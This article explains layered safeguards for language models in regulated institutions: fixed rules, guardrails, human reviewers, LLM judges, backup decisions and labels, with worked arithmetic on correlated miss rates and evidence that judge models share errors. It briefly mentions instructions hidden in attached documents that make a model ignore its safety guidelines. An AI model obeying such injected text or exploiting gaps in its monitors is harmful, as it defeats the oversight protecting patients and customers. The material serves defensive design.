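# Layered safeguards for language models in regulated institutions: overrides, backup decisions and labels on generated text

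## What can go wrong when an institution relies on generated text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Hospitals, banks, drug manufacturers and public bodies now use these models to draft letters, summaries and decisions, and sometimes to make the decisions. All of these institutions answer to a regulator for the results. They usually put several safeguards in sequence between the model and the person it affects, each meant to stop errors that the earlier ones missed. This arrangement is called layered safeguards. How well it works depends on the errors that reach it, and language models make errors that are hard to stop.

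### How a model writes, and how it errs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose a hospital's model has produced the words "take one tablet" and now gives "once" a probability of 0.70, "twice" 0.25 and "hourly" 0.05 (the figures are invented). If the software draws at random in proportion to those probabilities, as it commonly does, about one reply in four will continue with "twice". With a setting called temperature, T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This makes the replies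 more consistent but not more accurate, because if the most likely token is wrong, every patient gets the same wrong dose.

The random draw is only one reason why one question can get different answers. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks compiled by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, also lists small numerical differences between processors and slight changes in how a user phrases the request. Suppliers can update a model, or the hidden instructions that precede every request, without telling the customer, so a bank may be running a different system from the one it tested a few months earlier.

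A language model generates text without checking it against the facts, so a false statement that fits the patterns in its training text can come out as readily as a true one, and in the same assured prose. Such statements are called hallucinations. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model along with the question. FINOS considers that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, since the answer still blends the documents with what the model retained from training. One of its hypothetical cases is a summary of a loan application that mentions a prior bankruptcy the applicant never had. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, who give their own views, warns of a subtler form, in which generated text can get the trend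 right but the details badly wrong, especially when the details are financial figures.

Omissions are harder to spot than invented facts. In an example from FINOS, a model is asked who qualifies for a loan and gives a tidy answer that leaves out a regulatory exception stated in the bank's own policy. One cause is that a model can process only so much text at a time, so caveats may be lost when the documents exceed that limit. A reader can check an invented bankruptcy against the file, but will notice a missing exception only if they already know it should be there. The FINOS cases are hypothetical, so they show what to look for but not how often it happens.

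### Drafting and deciding

The effect of such an error depends on how the institution uses the text. In decision support, a person uses the text to make a decision, so a loan officer who reads about the invented bankruptcy can check the credit file and find no record of it. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without a person's decision, and the applicant is refused because of the invented bankruptcy.

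A loan officer who accepts every generated summary without opening a file is making decisions in name only. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions with less scrutiny than they need, which is known as automation bias. It also matters where in the process a person checks the work. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, wants human checks at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not just at its end. Earlier checks help because a person who sees only the final recommendation has little chance of noticing an early mistake that later steps have relied on.

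Finance has the better figures on how far institutions have moved from drafting text with AI to using it for decisions. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey that partly covered agents, meaning AI systems that can carry out actions as well as produce text. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions (the categories overlap). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year to approve customer outcomes, initiate payments or execute trades.

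Those figures are shares of firms, which are a poor measure of the share of decisions. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results also describe only the firms that took part rather than the whole sector.

A second survey, of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, produced higher figures. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, ran it, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, paid for it. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, reports that 76% of the executives expected AI to make risk decisions on its own within five years. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) adds that 10% said AI already makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in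 their banks. This does not contradict the British 2%, because the FT Longitude questions covered AI of every sort, including the older statistical models that banks have long used to score credit. The 10% therefore does not measure how many banks let language models decide loans. The 76% is a forecast by people whose employers are buying the technology. Neither survey covered hospitals.

### What a regulated institution owes

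Someone who asks a public chatbot a private question and acts on a bad answer generally bears the loss alone. Only 40% of consumers know that they have no recourse after following financial advice from general-purpose AI tools, according to FCA figures reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank or hospital serving a customer or patient, by contrast, has to be able to give reasons for what it did, produce a record, name a responsible person and offer a route of complaint.

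Generated text makes it harder to explain decisions and keep records. Merkeviciute's standard is that human bankers can always explain to customers and regulators how an outcome came about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that this is difficult when a model has billions of parameters. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more generated text, which is open to the same errors. Because the output is partly random, a bank also cannot reconstruct last year's letter by running the same request again. It has to store the request, the documents supplied, the model version and the output when the letter is generated.

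British regulators hold institutions responsible for the AI systems they deploy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's observations on good and poor practice, published in October 2026, call for senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. Four regulators added in a joint statement the same month that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The Competition and Markets Authority takes the same position in its guidance on agents bought from a supplier. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the British survey classed as highly material, and for those systems 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. A contract may let a bank recover money from its supplier, but the bank must still answer to the customer.

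*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, gives an example of a customer using the route of complaint. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and could not get the refund.

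Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct information elsewhere on the site was no defence, because customers have no duty to check one part of a site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

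People cite the case for more than it supports. It is a small-claims decision, and Air Canada weakened its position by relying on contract terms that it never put in evidence. The airline also gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision does not establish that a language model was involved. But Air Canada was liable because it had failed to take reasonable care over the words on its own site, and that reasoning applies whatever software produced them.

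### The path of one output

Two hypothetical requests illustrate where the safeguards apply. A patient asks through a hospital's website whether she should stop taking her blood thinner before a tooth extraction. A small business applies to a bank for a loan.

Before either request reaches the model, a fixed rule may apply. This is a condition coded outside the model that settles or redirects a case regardless of what the model would output. The hospital might send every message that mentions bleeding straight to a nurse, and the bank might send every loan above a set amount to a credit officer. Next, an automated check, often called a guardrail, inspects the input and can block or flag it. Among other things, it looks for text in an attached document that works as an instruction to the model, which FINOS lists as a way of making a model ignore its safety guidelines.

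After the model writes its draft, another automated check inspects it. This check can compare the dose in the reply with the patient's prescription, or the debts in the loan summary with the applicant's accounts. It should catch an invented bankruptcy if the software has access to a reliable register. It will probably miss an omitted warning unless somebody has already specified what a reply about blood thinners must contain.

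If a check flags the draft, or the system detects another sign that it may be wrong, the system passes the case from the model to another decision-maker. This is called a hand-over. The model's coverage is the share of cases it keeps. If a hospital's model keeps 900 out of 1,000 messages, its coverage is 90%.

A hand-over determines where a case goes, and the backup decision is what the institution does with the case when the model's output is unavailable, blocked or not trusted. The hospital might tell the patient in a standard reply to change nothing until a nurse has phoned her. The bank might have an officer assess the loan from the original documents, or hold the application open until one can. Institutions do not always choose their backup decision deliberately. If the patient's message goes into a queue on Friday evening and nobody opens it before Monday's extraction, the hospital's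 backup decision was not to reply. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and to stress-test their systems. Institutions also need a backup decision when nothing is wrong with the text, for instance when the supplier's service goes down.

Drafts that pass the checks go to a reviewer, the member of staff who reads the output and may override it. An override is a person's act of changing, rejecting, reversing or stopping what the system proposed or did. For example, the nurse deletes a sentence that advises the patient to stop her tablets, or the credit officer rejects a recommended refusal and grants the loan. Otherwise the reviewer gives approval, which means a named person's recorded acceptance before the text or decision takes effect. The record distinguishes approval from mere reading and provides the name of the person responsible, which a regulator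 will ask for. Fully automated decision-making has neither step, and the only people left in the process are those who receive the hand-overs and the complaints.

Released text may carry a status label, a visible statement of how it was produced and who, if anyone, approved it. The hospital's reply might end with "AI draft, approved by" and the nurse's name, while the bank's letter might state that the decision was automatic and that the applicant can ask for a person to review it. A label lets the recipient judge how much the text has been checked, but it doesn't correct any errors. According to Legal 500, the Competition and Markets Authority advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions.

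Correction after release is also an override, applied to a decision that has already taken effect. The institution has to repair the system and, separately, put right the individual case. Air Canada took up only the repair. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal for the money. A bank that finds an invented bankruptcy in one summary also has to check its other decisions, because the same fault may have led it to refuse applicants who never complained.

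These safeguards protect only outputs that pass through them. In the FT Longitude survey, 92% of the executives said that at least one model at their bank operated outside formal governance. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes these as large language models, but EconoTimes refers to AI models in general, so the figure for language models alone is uncertain. Sponsors who sell governance software also have an interest in a high figure. Even a much lower one would mean that some banks are generating text without assigning anyone to review it.

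## How several safeguards combine, and when they fail together

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. A second safeguard can catch most of the errors the first one misses, or almost none, depending on how often the two miss the same cases.

### From reactors to language models

The term "defense in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies backed their front lines with a deep system of trenches and strong points. NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, follows the idea to the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The people responsible for safety there set up "lines of defense" that included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase seems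 to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, to describe the safety design for extracting plutonium at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) points out that people have not always meant the same thing by the phrase.

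The fullest statement of the idea is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels of protection for a nuclear plant, each needed if the one before it fails. The first is cautious design and good construction, to prevent faults. The second is monitoring and control systems, to deal with faults that occur anyway. The third is safety systems for accidents the designers foresaw, and the fourth is further measures to limit a severe accident. The fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" and warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

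Hospitals know the idea of combining safeguards through the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier between a hazard and a patient is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that open and close at random. The patient is harmed when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by frontline staff. Others are latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes as weaknesses such as poor management decisions or flawed technology. The model can mislead here because one bad management decision can open holes in several slices at once, so the holes don't always line up by chance.

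The Swiss cheese model also gives less guidance than its popularity suggests. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, asked 85 healthcare quality professionals who said they knew the model well how it would make care safer. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice, although Perneger counted both answers as correct.

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will happen despite a plant's safeguards. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates the method's general use to a 2001 textbook. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it. If a pump fails once in ten years and each of two layers fails one time in a hundred, the accident should happen about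 once in 100,000 years. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists independence first among the attributes of a protection layer. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* says that LOPA's rules give no credit to a layer that is not independent.

Companies that deploy language models have adopted layered safeguards but mostly don't quantify how much protection they provide. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that industry has converged on layered checks that rest mainly on empirical evidence and rarely guarantee safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection each one adds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the techniques meant to make AI safe fail independently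 or in the same ways.

### Seven layers for drug manufacturing

In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, published by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) propose a set of layers for drug manufacturing. GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the quality rules that drug makers must follow. They consider tasks such as reviewing batch records and sorting customer complaints, where a model might make the decision itself.

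| Layer | Takes in | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrails | A request, such as a customer complaint | Check batch numbers and other data, impose a template, look for unusual or out-of-scope requests | A request fit for the model |
| Domain knowledge | The accepted request | Retrieves specifications, procedures and records of earlier cases | The request together with the documents |
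| Model selection | Suppliers' information about their models | Compares capabilities, built-in protections and openness, and records the reasons for the choice | A model suited to the task |
| Fine-tuning | The chosen model and "gold standard" examples from experts | Trains the model further, so that it keeps to a set form and vocabulary | The adapted model, which writes the output |
| Output guardrails | The model's output | Compare critical details, hold back low-confidence answers, compare repeated runs, possibly ask a second model | An output that has passed, or a flag |
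| System monitoring | Live results and confidence scores | Compares performance with the tested baseline, gives a sample of cases to a person as well, hands doubtful cases to staff | Decisions, hand-overs and performance data |
| Explainability and transparency | Records from every step | Keeps an audit trail and helps staff trace how the model reached an output | Evidence for later reviews |

When a manufacturer has all seven safeguards, only some of them can stop a wrong decision in an individual case. The guardrails can, and so can the hand-overs that result from monitoring. Retrieval, model selection and fine-tuning make the model err less often. An audit trail doesn't stop a wrong decision by itself, but it may help staff find a fault that has already affected other batches.

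Bechmann and Albrechtsen want the choice of layers to depend on the risk, so not every use needs every layer. The finished system should miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces. Their article proposes a framework but reports no trial of it, so it gives no miss rate for any single layer or for all of them combined. It also leaves out cost and processing time.

### Multiplying the miss rates

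A safeguard's miss rate is the share of errors reaching it that it lets through. The residual error rate is the share of all cases in which an error gets past every safeguard. If e is the model's error rate and m₁, m₂ and so on are the miss rates of n safeguards, the residual error rate R is

R = e × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this product of miss rates to attacks on generative systems, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, applies it to barriers against accidents. The calculation holds only if the safeguards miss errors independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the next.

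A hypothetical hospital generates 10,000 draft letters, 200 of which contain a harmful error. An automated check catches 60% of the errors, leaving 80. A reviewer catches 35% of those, so 52 reach patients. The residual error rate is 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.52%.

Suppose half of the errors are easy to spot, such as a dose ten times too high, and half are hard, such as a missing warning.

| Errors | Number | Check catches | Left for the reviewer | Reviewer catches | Released |
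|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Hard | 100 | 25% | 75 | 10% | 67.5 |
| All | 200 | 60% | 80 | 13% | 69.5 |

About 70 errors now get through both safeguards, a third more than the formula predicted, although neither safeguard is worse on average. The reviewer would still catch 35% of the errors in a test on all 200. But the check removes nearly all the easy errors first. Of the 80 errors that reach the reviewer, 75 are hard, so the reviewer catches only 13% of them.

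The general form of the formula allows for this:

R = e × m₁ × c₂ × c₃ × … × cₙ

Here c₂ is the second safeguard's miss rate on errors that the first missed, c₃ is the third's on errors that the first two missed, and so on. This version, with conditional miss rates, always holds because each rate applies only to the errors that remain at that step. In the hospital, c₂ is 0.87, not 0.65, and the residual error rate is about 0.70%.

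The same two average catch rates can leave very different numbers of errors reaching patients. In the test on all 200 errors, the reviewer catches 70. If the check had missed all 70, only 10 errors would reach patients. If the check had already caught all 70, 80 would reach patients, the same number as without a reviewer. The hospital can find out how many errors get past both safeguards only by testing the reviewer on drafts that have already passed the check.

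### What makes safeguards fail together

The only connection between the check and the reviewer in this example is that the same errors are hard for both to catch. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, traces this point to earlier work on software. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently developed programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson measured how far the failures of separately written versions of a program departed from independence.

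In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail on the same case. The cause may be the difficulty of the case or the way the institution built its system. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes chemical plants whose protection layers are "almost" independent but share a power supply or a component, or are placed where one fire could disable them all.

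Safeguards in a hospital might fail together because they rely on the same source document. Suppose the document store still holds a dosing guideline that the hospital has replaced. The model copies the old dose into a draft letter. An automated check finds the dose in the cited guideline and passes the draft. A nurse then opens the same guideline from a link, sees that the figures match and approves the letter. Neither the nurse nor the automated check has tested whether the guideline itself is right.

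A comparison with the patient's current prescription, held in another system, might catch this error. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives a similar example, in which operators can detect a failure of a detector's cooling from its flow, pressure or temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Using different kinds of safeguards makes them more likely to fail independently but does not guarantee it, and duplicating the same safeguard helps even less. If the prescription system takes its standard doses from the old guideline, the comparison would not catch the error.

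How well reviewers catch errors can also depend on the check that comes before them. Joseph Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, on finance and insurance, refers to psychological studies in which people monitoring for rare events became desensitised and came to rely on automated answers. An effective check makes errors rarer. The reviewer in the invented example would find a harmful error in one draft out of 50 without the check and about one in 124 with it, even before any loss of attention. The catch rate will fall further if the reviewer also assumes that the check has dealt with the serious mistakes, a form of automation bias in which the reviewer trusts the safeguard too much, rather than the model.

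A second language model can judge the first model's drafts. It receives each draft, often with the sources, and returns a verdict or a score. A judge costs little to run and can check every draft without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by using one model's answers to mark another's. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Bechmann and Albrechtsen accept a judge only as a supplement in drug manufacturing, since two language models can have overlapping weaknesses.

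### How similar language models' errors are

How much a judge adds therefore depends on how often models err together. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure for legal questions, with the models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

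Several researchers express this overlap as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Kohli (2026) obtained this result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

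Some of those errors are debatable, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But other tasks gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that ten small open-weight judges (whose trained parameters are public) were worth 3.5 independent votes when picking the better of two replies. They caution that this figure measures lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

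Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A bank that buys its drafting model from one leading supplier and its judge from another may therefore gain less than it expects. The evidence is mixed, however. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated less across model families than within them (0.34 against 0.53), but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from different companies and leading models from the same company.

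People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models when they forecast events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is some reason to prefer a human reviewer to another model, but the figures compare people with people and models with models, not people with models. A reviewer who reads a fluent, confident draft before forming an opinion may well repeat its mistake.

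Breeden takes a more favourable view of judges. He blames their shared bias mostly on vague questions, such as whether a message is "ethical". He suggests that an institution instead list statements that are true of any compliant message and have the judge test each one. For a letter about blood thinners, one statement might be that it tells the patient not to stop her tablets without advice. Two studies give some reason to doubt him. In the main tests by Hossain and colleagues, judges given the same style of instruction shared no more errors than judges given different styles, and Kohli's result held across three versions of the instructions. However, neither study tested lists of statements like Breeden's.

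Yang's measurements, which come closest to the layered systems described here, cover safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two language-model judges together missed 5.2% of the harmful actions, compared with the 1.1% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. One judge combined with a set of fixed rules missed only slightly more than multiplication predicted. The rules match patterns in the text, so there is little reason to expect them to fail where a language model does. Yang does not claim to have proved that the safeguards fail independently, and nobody was trying to get around them during the test.

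Either of those two judges alone missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and adding the other still cut the misses by half. If their errors had been independent, it would have cut them by nine tenths. The LOPA rule of giving no credit to a dependent layer would therefore understate the second judge's value, while multiplying the two miss rates would greatly overstate it.

### False alarms add up

An error gets out only if every safeguard misses it, but a sound draft is held up if any one of them flags it. If each safeguard wrongly flags a share f of sound drafts, and these mistakes are independent, the share of sound drafts with at least one false alarm is

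1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Suppose the invented hospital's check flags 5% of its 9,800 sound drafts. It would then raise 490 false alarms while catching 120 real errors, so four flags in five would be wrong. A second check with the same rate would raise the number of false alarms to about 956, and a third to about 1,398. At five minutes each, reviewing the 466 false alarms added by the second check would take almost 39 hours of staff time.

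The hospital has to weigh that time against the errors the second check would catch. If the second check catches 60% of errors independently of the first, it stops 48 of the remaining 80 before the reviewer sees them, with about ten false alarms per error caught. If it tends to miss the same errors as the first, it stops only about 24, with about twenty false alarms each. Overlap can also reduce the extra work, since two checks that flag the same sound drafts create fewer additional false alarms. A second check identical to the first would add no false alarms and catch no further errors.

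### Are more layers always safer?

In theory, adding a safeguard cannot increase the number of errors released if it only blocks drafts and nothing else changes. The formula is multiplied by the new safeguard's miss rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the result falls or stays the same. In practice, both conditions can fail.

A reviewer may read faster once an automated check is in place, and so catch fewer errors. With no check, a reviewer who catches 35% of errors lets 130 of the 200 out. If the hospital adds a weak check that catches 20%, 160 errors reach the reviewer. If the reviewer then catches fewer than about 19% of those, more than 130 get out, and the letters are more dangerous than they were without the check. This could not happen with the stronger check in the earlier example, because only 80 errors get past it even if the reviewer catches nothing. The main concern is therefore a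 weak check that staff believe to be strong.

An added layer cannot always block an error on its own. In a panel that decides by majority, a judge that spots an error can be outvoted. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli's panel was no more than 0.2 percentage points better than its best member on any of the three main sets of questions, and on one it was 6.5 points worse. The eleven-judge panel that Hossain and colleagues assembled from strong and weak models had more independent information than their three leading models, but it was right less often (91.5% against 93.3%). *SynthAVE* is an exception because its panel beat every individual judge. Letting any single judge block a draft would keep judges from being outvoted, but the false alarms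 would add up.

Improving an existing layer can also be wasted effort. When Yang added more rules to his fixed-rule layer, it missed noticeably fewer harmful actions in tests on its own. But when he combined the layer with three judges, the new rules caught no additional harmful actions, because the judges already caught everything those rules did. A hospital or bank can therefore learn little from a supplier's figure for a safeguard tested alone about what it would gain by adding that safeguard.

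The IAEA group held that having several elements of defence does not justify running a reactor without one of them. An institution with several layers can be tempted to carry on when one is out of action. If the check at the invented hospital breaks down and the hospital keeps sending letters because a nurse still reads them, the number of harmful errors released per 10,000 letters rises from about 70 to 130. The number will be higher still if the nurse has come to rely on the check.

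## Which cases are taken away from the model

Automated checks and reviewers work on text that a model has already written. An institution can also keep a case away from the model, or take it back when the model seems likely to be wrong. This keeps the model's errors on those cases from reaching anyone, but whoever handles the cases instead will also make some errors.

Keeping a whole task away from the model requires only a judgement about how much harm an error could do. A fixed rule that picks out individual cases requires data that software can read reliably. Taking away only the cases the model would probably get wrong is the most selective method, but it requires an estimate of the chance of error in each case, and language models don't provide a dependable one.

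### Limits by task

Some intensive care doctors already use language models informally. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits for Australian units. It sorts tasks into three tiers by how much an error could harm the patient, whether staff could reverse the resulting decision, and how much judgement a clinician needs to use the output safely.

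| Tier | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Drafting discharge summaries and handover notes, preparing teaching material | A clinician reviews the text before use |
| 2, moderate risk | Summarising guidelines, preparing case summaries for ward rounds, generating checklists | A clinician checks the output against the source or the patient's record and treats it only as advice |
| 3, high risk | Drug doses, ventilator settings, triage, prognosis, end-of-life decisions | Only in governed research or controlled pilots |

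The same output can belong to different risk tiers depending on its use. A trainee who asks a model for resuscitation steps to revise for an exam is doing a low-risk task. If the trainee might apply those steps in an emergency, the task moves up a tier and someone must check the steps against an authoritative source.

A more advanced model does not move a task to a lower tier, because the tiers depend on the consequences of an error. Hospitals therefore don't have to revise their limits every time a supplier releases a new model. Accuracy still matters, though, because Devanand and colleagues justify the third tier's limits partly by saying that no one has validated language models for its tasks. Their literature search ended in January 2025, so it did not cover the models that hospitals can now buy.

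Placing discharge summaries in the lowest tier is open to question because it assumes that staff will readily notice errors and can reverse them. That is a fair assumption for a wrong date of birth, but a summary that omits the instruction to restart a blood thinner looks complete, and the patient may have a stroke before anyone notices the omission. The framework is presented as expert consensus without prospective validation, so it gives hospitals a reasoned starting point but no estimate of how many errors the tiers prevent.

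### A ban that is still a draft

European regulators have proposed a stricter limit for drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 22* (PIC/S is an association of medicines inspectorates) is a draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it would allow only models that have stopped learning and that always give the same output for the same input, and it states that manufacturers should not use large language models. Manufacturers could still use large language models for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

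Requiring identical outputs makes a model easier to test, because an inspector who repeats a test should get the same result, but it does not make the model more accurate. Bechmann and Albrechtsen point out that a manufacturer could configure a language model to answer consistently, or store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes back. Even then, a successful test on one complaint would not show how the model handles the same complaint worded slightly differently. The stronger argument for the ban is that manufacturers have little evidence of how often language models fail at critical tasks.

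The draft's ban on generative AI may be changed or dropped. Consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2025 (Barton, 2025, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on GMP Annex 11, Chapter 4, and New Annex 22*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledges in *Good manufacturing practice*, its notice of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, that the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how reliably automated checks can control hallucinations and what evidence would justify relying on those checks. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain closed to generative AI whatever the safeguards.

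*New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the agency's inspectors plan to send the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date. PharmTech (2026) still described the annex as a draft in August 2026. Manufacturers designing a system now therefore have to allow for either a ban or conditional permission.

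Even under a final ban, manufacturers would decide which applications are critical. A model that summarises batch records has no direct impact on the product if a person decides whether to release the batch. But if that person relies on the summary without opening the records, an omission can lead them to release a faulty batch for sale.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

An institution can allow a model to do a task but withhold certain cases from it. It can write these limits into the prompt (the instructions the model receives with each case) or code them as fixed rules outside the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the Santander banking group's AI laboratory, compares the two methods.

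The study used 300 artificial cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk. Each case had a risk score and a completeness score, both between 0 and 1, an amount of money, and up to five regulatory flags. The system had to approve the case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and give reasons. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024.

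In one version, the model received the bank's policy in its prompt and applied it unaided. The other version added eight fixed rules, which the researchers call hard gates. Seven ran before the model. For example, the software declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. The eighth overrode the model's decision when the completeness score was below 0.3. Together, the gates decided 32.7% of the cases.

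This version also had three controls on the cases left to the model. The software sent back reasons that were very short or repetitive and escalated the case after two failed retries. It had the model generate three candidate decisions in a separate step before choosing one. It fixed the random numbers in advance so the model could not adapt its answer to them.

| Measure | Policy in the prompt only | With rules outside the model |
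|---|---|---|
| Deferrals that were vacuous | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Information in deferrals (0 to 1) | 0.298 | 0.766 |
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.433 | 0.884 |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well the decisions match the correct ones and accounts for some decisions being more common than others. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

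A deferral is vacuous if it gives the next person handling the case almost no useful information. In one example, the model wrote that the case needed further review "due to the complexity of the situation" but cited no figure or flag from the file. The researchers scored these texts with a checklist of features, such as a cited number, a named missing item or the word "because". They did not ask bank staff whether the deferrals were useful.

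The researchers also did not apply the checklist to deferrals that came from a gate. They gave these full marks automatically, because the software fills in a template with the measured value, the threshold and what would resolve the problem. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote were vacuous, which is no better than with the prompt alone. For the overall share to fall to 7.4%, the gates must have produced roughly four fifths of all deferrals. The improvement therefore came from the third of cases that the gates took away from the model.

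The drop from 27% to 7% could also be due to chance (p = 0.162), because the model on its own deferred so few cases that the 27% is a rough estimate. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed information from the files. In that test, 45.3% of deferrals were vacuous under the prompt, compared with 8.8% with the rules.

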